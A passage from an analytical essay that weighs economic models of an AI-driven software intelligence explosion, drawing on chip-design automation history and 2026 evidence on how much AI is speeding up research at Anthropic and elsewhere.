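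The estimates of research computing are also far too low. For OpenAI, the paper's method implies spending of about $30 million on research computing in 2023 and 2024 combined, whereas the company spent about $1 billion in 2024 alone. This error would affect σ only if its proportion changed over time, which it may have done, because the division of computing between experiments and training has probably changed a good deal since 2014.

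Whitfill and Wu checked their results in several ways:

| Data used | σ with ordinary computing | σ with full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 and 2.58 fall on opposite sides of the dividing line. The evidence that labour can easily replace computing therefore depends on how they measured prices, while the evidence against it depends on a guess about how companies divided their computing.

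No one appears to have published a better estimate since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, reviewed the evidence in September 2026, called their findings inconclusive and listed no alternative estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published a month later, puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 49 percent, but its model deliberately leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training. The 49 percent is therefore the estimated chance that AI labour could replace human labour fast enough, assuming that experiments do not hold it back.

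### Could AI researchers get by with fewer experiments?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the survey of idea production with Ho, think the need for experiments would probably hold back software research. They argue that the computing power available to AI researchers has grown along with their number, so one cannot tell from past software progress what more researchers would achieve with the same chips.

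The objection is right about the data, but it shows only that the effect of a fixed stock of chips is unknown, not that progress would stall.

One reply is that AI researchers could get more from each experiment by checking the code more carefully, stopping unpromising runs early, and thinking harder about which ideas to test. This must help to some extent, because a company that halves its useless experiments frees computing power it would otherwise have to buy. But if one experiment in ten currently leads to an improvement, even perfect selection could produce at most ten times as many improvements from the same number of experiments. Any further gain would have to come from larger improvements.

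Researchers could also run smaller experiments, which means a higher x in Whitfill and Wu's equation. An AI system that could learn as much from a model a tenth of the size could run ten times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed x, however large, provides a single jump and does not change the condition for an explosion. To keep accelerating on the same chips, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

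The most important reply is that more efficient software increases both inputs to research, labour and computing. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many experimental models of a given ability. In the constant-elasticity function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the limit in the earlier table disappears.

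This works only if the company uses efficiency gains to reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Chan and colleagues note that the gains do not help if developers use them to train more capable models, because an experiment at the new, larger scale needs as much computing power as before. A company with enough chips for ten full-size experiments could use a doubling of efficiency to run 20 experiments on models as capable as today's, or ten on models that would previously have needed twice the computing power. It could choose the first option for a while, build up a huge, cheap AI workforce, and train a more capable model later. The amount of AI labour would then explode before intelligence did.

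Estimates of r are lower if better software has always reduced the computing that experiments need, because past research effort then grew faster than a count of chips suggests. In the calculation based on OpenAI, computing power grew by 1.3 a year and software efficiency by 1.1, so effective computing for experiments grew by 2.4. Total research effort then grew by about 1.9 a year instead of 1.15, and r falls from 0.96 to about 0.6. If software efficiency instead rises ten-fold a year and the other inputs triple, r is about 0.9.

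Experiments that need less computing power remove the fixed limit on research effort, but on these figures progress would still slow gradually. An explosion would be more likely if progress depends on the number of full-size experiments. That number grew much more slowly than effective computing power, so researchers would account for more of past progress.

AI researchers could also concentrate on work that needs little computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI will probably help most where checking a result takes little computing, as when programmers make an existing model run faster, and least where it takes a lot, as with a new basic design for models. The gains from easily checked work can run out. If two processes each account for half of a model's cost and AI makes one of them free, the model becomes only twice as efficient. Similarly, code that already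 uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Several of these replies assume that small experiments give the right answer for large models. Results for most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested support this assumption. When they removed several later improvements from a Transformer, the older and newer versions improved with size at nearly the same rate. The choice between two common training methods also made about the same difference at every size they tried. Small experiments are therefore a good guide to improvements like these.

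The largest improvement was different because the Transformer's lead over the older LSTM design grew with scale. A single small experiment would have underestimated it, but a researcher who compared several small sizes would have seen the lead growing, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Such comparisons can show which ideas are worth testing at a larger scale, even if they can't show exactly how large the gain will be.

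Small experiments have also misled the whole field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data, but they recommended too little data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the experiments and partly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and set up training. The corrected rules came out in 2022. This correction is the source of the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to dividing computing power better, although nobody knows how many developers had followed the original rules closely.

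AI researchers might have caught some of those errors sooner, because not all of them came from a lack of chips, but they would still have needed larger runs to be sure. Such mistakes could build up as a company went through more rounds of improvement without a full-size test.

A permanent shortage of chips might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past inventions may have worked best at large scale because developers expected to have more computing power every year. They had little reason to look for methods that suited a fixed amount, although academic laboratories with few chips already look for such methods to some extent. AI researchers might therefore find improvements that do not appear in the historical record. This is plausible, but no one has measured how quickly such research would progress.

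Limits on computing power would probably slow automated software research considerably, but they are less rigid than the limits a fab places on chip research. Software researchers can find ways to run many of their tests with less computing, whereas chip engineers cannot get many times more trial wafers through a finished fab by working out better methods.

### Waiting for results

More chips would not remove every delay. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) points out that some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. Extra computing power lets a company run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner. Similarly, a second fab doubles the number of wafer trials without shortening any of them.

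Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers are trying to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. The idea production function leaves out this limit. If λ is constant in that function, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

He therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises with better methods of dividing and coordinating the work, such as software for managing teams of AI agents. If these methods improve as quickly as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecast is unchanged. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress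 without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes. Trammell expects this to produce a large jump in the number that can usefully work together. But copies of one system tend to have the same blind spots, so a million of them may try the same few ideas. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

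In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. It could be years for a round that requires new chips, months for one that trains a new model, and much less for one that changes only the software around a model.

Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds keep getting shorter quickly enough. Halving the length each time is enough, as in Yudkowsky's crude calculation. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time has no limit. Growth then never becomes infinite, however large the improvement in each round.

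Growth can still be extremely fast even if the rounds never get shorter. Suppose every round takes three months and the gain in each round equals the square of the current level. A technology that starts at level 1 then reaches 2, 6, 42 and about 1,800 by the end of the year. Those returns are far higher than any estimate for AI software.

With more realistic returns, a three-month wait matters a great deal. If automation doubled software efficiency every month, a company that had to train a new model from scratch to benefit would fall three doublings behind during each run. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to shorten the wait. Developers can keep improving the same model after its main training, or use gains in training efficiency to reach a given level of ability sooner. If training efficiency doubles, a three-month run takes about six weeks, unless the developer uses the gain to train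 a more capable model instead.

No one knows how far either method can go. Improvements made after the main training may eventually run out, and the developer would then have to train a new model. Shorter training runs put less computing power into each new model, so the developer has to choose between a quick successor and a more capable one.

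## What has automating research achieved so far?

Chip designers have automated parts of their work since the 1970s, and AI developers have recently begun to do the same. Design software made chip designers far more productive, but the industry used the gain to design more complicated chips, and its research effort kept rising. In AI, the best outside estimate is that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, improved them about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before, mostly because of AI. People still do some of the work in both fields, so neither case directly tests full automation. But models of automated research make different predictions about how much partial automation should achieve, and the two cases can help us choose between them.

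### What design software took over

In the early 1970s, engineers drew a chip's layout by hand, and technicians cut the pattern into sheets of film. Over the next two decades, software took over placing the components and routing the wires between them. With logic synthesis, which spread from the late 1980s, an engineer describes what a circuit should do in something like a programming language, and a program works out which logic gates to use. Other programs do much of the verification, by simulating the design or proving mathematically that two versions of it behave identically. Engineers also reuse large blocks from earlier chips.

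The industry's roadmap estimated how much these methods saved. ITRS (2001) put the cost of designing a low-power chip for a handheld organiser at about $15 million, compared with $342 million without the advances in design technology since 1993. Andrew Kahng, a computer scientist who worked on the roadmap for years, presented a later version of the calculation in 2013, as reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*. In that version, a chip for a portable consumer device cost about $40 million to design in 2011 and would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances made from 1993 to 2009.

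The later figures imply a 190-fold gain in 16 years, or a doubling about every two years. This matches the pace of Moore's law, probably because the figures partly reflect what the industry needed to happen. Another chapter of *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) calculated that designers' productivity had to double with each manufacturing generation to keep their freedom in using the extra transistors. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016) explains that the roadmap assigned a productivity gain to each new design technology, and that some of these gains were forecasts.

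The calculation also overstates what the tools were worth, because no company would have paid $7.7 billion to design a phone chip. Without the software, it would have made a simpler one. Still, the calculation is close to the comparison Yudkowsky wanted when he asked how much later Intel's next chips would arrive if its engineers had only old computers.

Chip design remained expensive. In 2001 the ITRS roadmap warned that the number of transistors on a chip was growing faster than designers' ability to use them well. The recent estimate of $725 million for a 2-nanometre chip comes from a different source and describes a much larger chip, but design costs have clearly risen. According to the roadmap, design and verification took months or years and often overran, while manufacturing took weeks and its timing was predictable. AI that did only the computer-based part of chip development could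 therefore save a lot of time, even if trial wafers took as long as before.

### What the tools imply for the base rate

Shulman imagines computers joining the research workforce, but they were already helping chip researchers throughout the period that Bloom and colleagues studied. The 18-fold rise in research effort leaves out most of that help because it measures spending, not how much more each researcher could do with a faster computer.

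Suppose that better computers and software added half a doubling to research effort each time chips doubled. Half is only an illustration, but it would be about right if design made up half of chip research and the roadmap's figures were accurate. The problems must then have been getting harder much faster than the measured β of 0.2 implies, because that figure counts the extra researchers but not the help from computers. With λ at 1, the true β would be 0.7 and r would be 1.4.

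That lower return would apply to researchers whose tools had stopped improving. If the tools kept improving, each doubling of chips would double the number of AI researchers and add another half a doubling from better tools. Subtracting 0.7 for the harder problems leaves 0.8 of a doubling, so the pace of research would rise by about 75 percent. The measured β of 0.2 gives the same answer, since 1 minus 0.2 is also 0.8. Past help from computers therefore doesn't change the estimate, and an r of 5 is still the right figure for replacing people with AI.

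In the same illustration, the feedback from computers alone was 1.4 × 0.5, or 0.7, which is too weak to have caused an explosion.

The cancellation fails if the tools stop improving. The steady gains came from automating one step after another, and each step, such as routing wires, can be automated only once. AI researchers might also replace the old tools, and adding the gains from both would then count some gains twice. In the worst case, with no further help from tools, r for chips would be 1.4 and the return to researchers' labour alone would be about 0.9. That leaves a far smaller margin than the figure of about 3 did, and it depends on a number that nobody has measured for chip research as a whole.

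### AI in chip design

Engineers still placed a chip's largest blocks, such as its memories, partly by hand after most other layout work had been automated. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system that learned to place these blocks by trial and error. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google used the system to help design its own AI chips, which later AI would run on.

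Other engineers disputed the result. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s, often did as well or better. Kahng, who had also calculated the savings from design tools, retracted the admiring commentary he had written to accompany the Google paper. Google replied that the critics had not trained the system on other chips first, as the method requires, and had given it much less computing power. *Nature*, which had published the Google paper, investigated and let it stand, with an addendum in 2024. Google now calls the system AlphaChip and says it has used it for every generation of its AI chips since 2020.

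Even if Google is right, AlphaChip improves only one step of a long process and would hardly change r. The dispute is more useful as a warning that evidence about AI's contribution can be hard to interpret, even for a task with numerical scores. Experts could not agree on whether AI beat existing software, partly because the results depended on how well each side had set up the other's method.

Companies have since applied AI to other steps. Synopsys and Cadence, the largest makers of design software, sell products that use machine learning to search through design options. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps those that score best. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important piece of the software for training Google's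 Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent. Partial automation typically speeds up a whole process much less than it speeds up individual parts, which makes claims about AI development hard to interpret.

### Code and working time at AI companies

AI companies and their observers report speed-ups of very different sizes, largely because some measure code, others ask staff about their own productivity, and others estimate the overall pace of progress.

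| Measure | Date | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day at Anthropic | April to June 2026 | 8-fold |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity | August 2025 | 1.5-fold |
| The same | April 2026 | 4-fold |
| The same, from informal reports | Autumn 2026 | About 12-fold |
| Value of respondents' own work, METR survey | March 2026 | 2-fold |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic, METR estimate | Year to October 2026 | 1.9-fold |

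Anthropic's figure for code compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI models and studies their effect on research, estimated what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI sped up nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas function, output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

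This hardly changes if code and other work are poor substitutes. Researchers would then move time from coding to whatever work was holding them back. For the amount of code to have risen eight-fold despite this shift, AI must have sped up coding enormously, which would have freed a lot of time for other work.

The estimate is much more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eight-fold rise by 1.8, near the middle of that range, lowers the gain in output to 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's thought AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half the remaining code might have very little value, which would lower the gain to 1.6. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

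The productivity gains that staff report in surveys have grown. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 132 engineers and researchers reported a 50 percent gain in August 2025. They also said that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Some of this extra work may be valuable, but it is probably worth less than average, because people usually do their most important tasks anyway.

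There are good reasons to discount people's estimates of their own speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents put the value of their work at twice what it would be without AI, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before. That month METR (2026) also reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and judged it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to explain how it got from the fourfold figure to its view of overall progress, or at least to let outsiders check the reasoning.

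### Controlled trials

METR's doubts come from a trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

The AI systems in that trial are long out of date, and METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and they now appeared to be 18 percent faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns that many people have wrongly quoted the 18 percent as a METR finding. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated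 a gain of 6 percent over the whole sample and 12 percent on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help most.

METR (2026) considers the trial's data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the trial likely understates the gain. The same problem will affect any future trial that depends on volunteers.

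METR (2026) then tried a cheaper method. It had a language model review 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff had done with an AI coding tool in January 2026, and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates apply only to tasks for which people chose to use AI, and nobody did the tasks without AI to check them. The controlled trials show a small gain from the tools of late 2025, which is probably an underestimate, and they did not test the much better systems of late 2026.

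### The overall pace of progress

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

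Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

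METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index covers tasks with clear right answers, at which AI improves fastest, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less.

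Anthropic's own statements moved towards METR's estimate during 2026. Its formal threshold for dramatic acceleration requires overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the document published with the model, said the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In August, the company's public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

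By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. But it decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz (2026) disputes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is much smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so we can learn little from the decision about how fast research was going. METR (2026) offers a more useful judgement. It tested Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

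There appears to be no comparable estimate for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold, but that measures how much it uses AI, not how much its research benefits. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve figures cover only particular programs. One company's progress is a poor guide to a whole field, as Intel's was in chips. METR's lower figure for all developers may be closer to what the AI industry has experienced.

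### Where scientists now get stuck

Other sciences offer a larger sample. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. The scientists said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Saving that much of a 40-hour week would let them do about 20 percent more work.

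Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. About 44 percent of all the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. About 41 percent had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25 percent had a smaller one.

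The task models predict such a backlog when AI speeds up some stages of research but not others. But the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and a backlog is not always a sign of waste. If AI makes hypotheses almost effortless to generate, scientists should have more than they can test, and they gain if they test only the best. The survey did not measure whether their experiments had become more successful.

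In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing, the stages furthest from the laboratory, accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. Hall explains that a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out what it does. AI research lies between the two, because some of its results are much easier to check than others.

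### Do the speed-ups fit the models?

METR's estimates imply a speed-up of research labour that can be compared with the other evidence. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, and software and training compute each normally supply half of AI progress, then overall progress at 1.9 times the normal pace means that AI made software progress about 2.4 times as fast. How much faster labour had to become to produce this depends on labour's share of the research input in a Cobb-Douglas function.

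| METR's estimate of the overall pace | Software progress, gain from AI | Labour gain needed if its share is one half | Labour gain needed if its share is one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 1.9 (Anthropic) | 2.4-fold | 6-fold | 15-fold |
| 2.8 (top of the range) | 3.9-fold | 15-fold | 58-fold |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, made a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded that labour must have become four to nine times as fast, then raised this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Her estimate is close to the twelve-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff.

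But the lower estimate fits other evidence equally well. An overall pace of 1.4 requires a labour gain of 2.7, which is almost exactly what Kwa derived from the code figures before correcting for wordiness, and not far from the two-fold gain in METR's survey. So the evidence supports a labour speed-up of either two- to three-fold or six-fold or more. The larger speed-up depends on Anthropic's index, redacted evidence, and staff reports of a kind that have been badly wrong before. It still deserves serious weight, because METR's staff saw the redacted evidence and settled on an overall pace of about two, but the smaller speed-up is far from ruled out.

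If the 1.9 is right, it is evidence against some of the more pessimistic models. A 2.4-fold gain exceeds the two-fold limit implied by an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and computing power, with labour's share at one half. With labour's share at one third, an elasticity of 0.7 allows a gain of at most 2.6-fold, and approaching that limit would take nearly unlimited labour. Whitfill and Wu's elasticity estimate of about zero fits worst. However, AI may also have helped Anthropic get more out of its chips, and the calculation attributes that gain to labour. The lower figure of 1.4 would rule out much less.

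The 1.9 is also relevant to Forethought's simulation, which assumed that full automation would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast. A gain of 2.4 before full automation would suggest that the bottom of that range is too low.

None of this establishes that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much labour each improvement in software adds. Anthropic staff's estimates of the increase in labour rose from four-fold in April to about twelve-fold in the autumn, or 1.6 doublings. If software efficiency had been growing ten-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and then grew 2.4 times as fast, it would have doubled about four times over those six months, and each doubling would have added roughly 0.4 of a doubling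 in labour.

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.7, the return to labour alone at ten-fold growth, gives about 0.3, and self-sustaining acceleration needs more than 1. This figure is rough because it relies on weak staff estimates, and it leaves out any savings in the computing that experiments need. Still, both inputs would have to be almost twice as high for the product to reach 1. The product could become high later, because the task models predict that labour gains rise steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks.

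The next year or two of data should make it easier to tell which models are right. If staff report that AI's contribution has quadrupled again, the pace of software progress should double again if labour's share is one half, but barely change if experiments are the bottleneck. In the second case, Anthropic would resemble the chip designers, whose tools improved 190-fold while chips kept to their old schedule. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year, so a stall in 2027 would be evidence for the models with low elasticities.

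Companies could also record how their researchers' time is changing. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, a six-fold gain in labour is possible only if people do no more than 17 percent of the tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, people could still do about 40 percent. Anthropic could find out which assumption is closer by checking which tasks its researchers still do themselves. It could also count the finished ideas that are waiting for chips. If that number grew, AI research would have developed the same bottleneck that scientists report in their laboratories.
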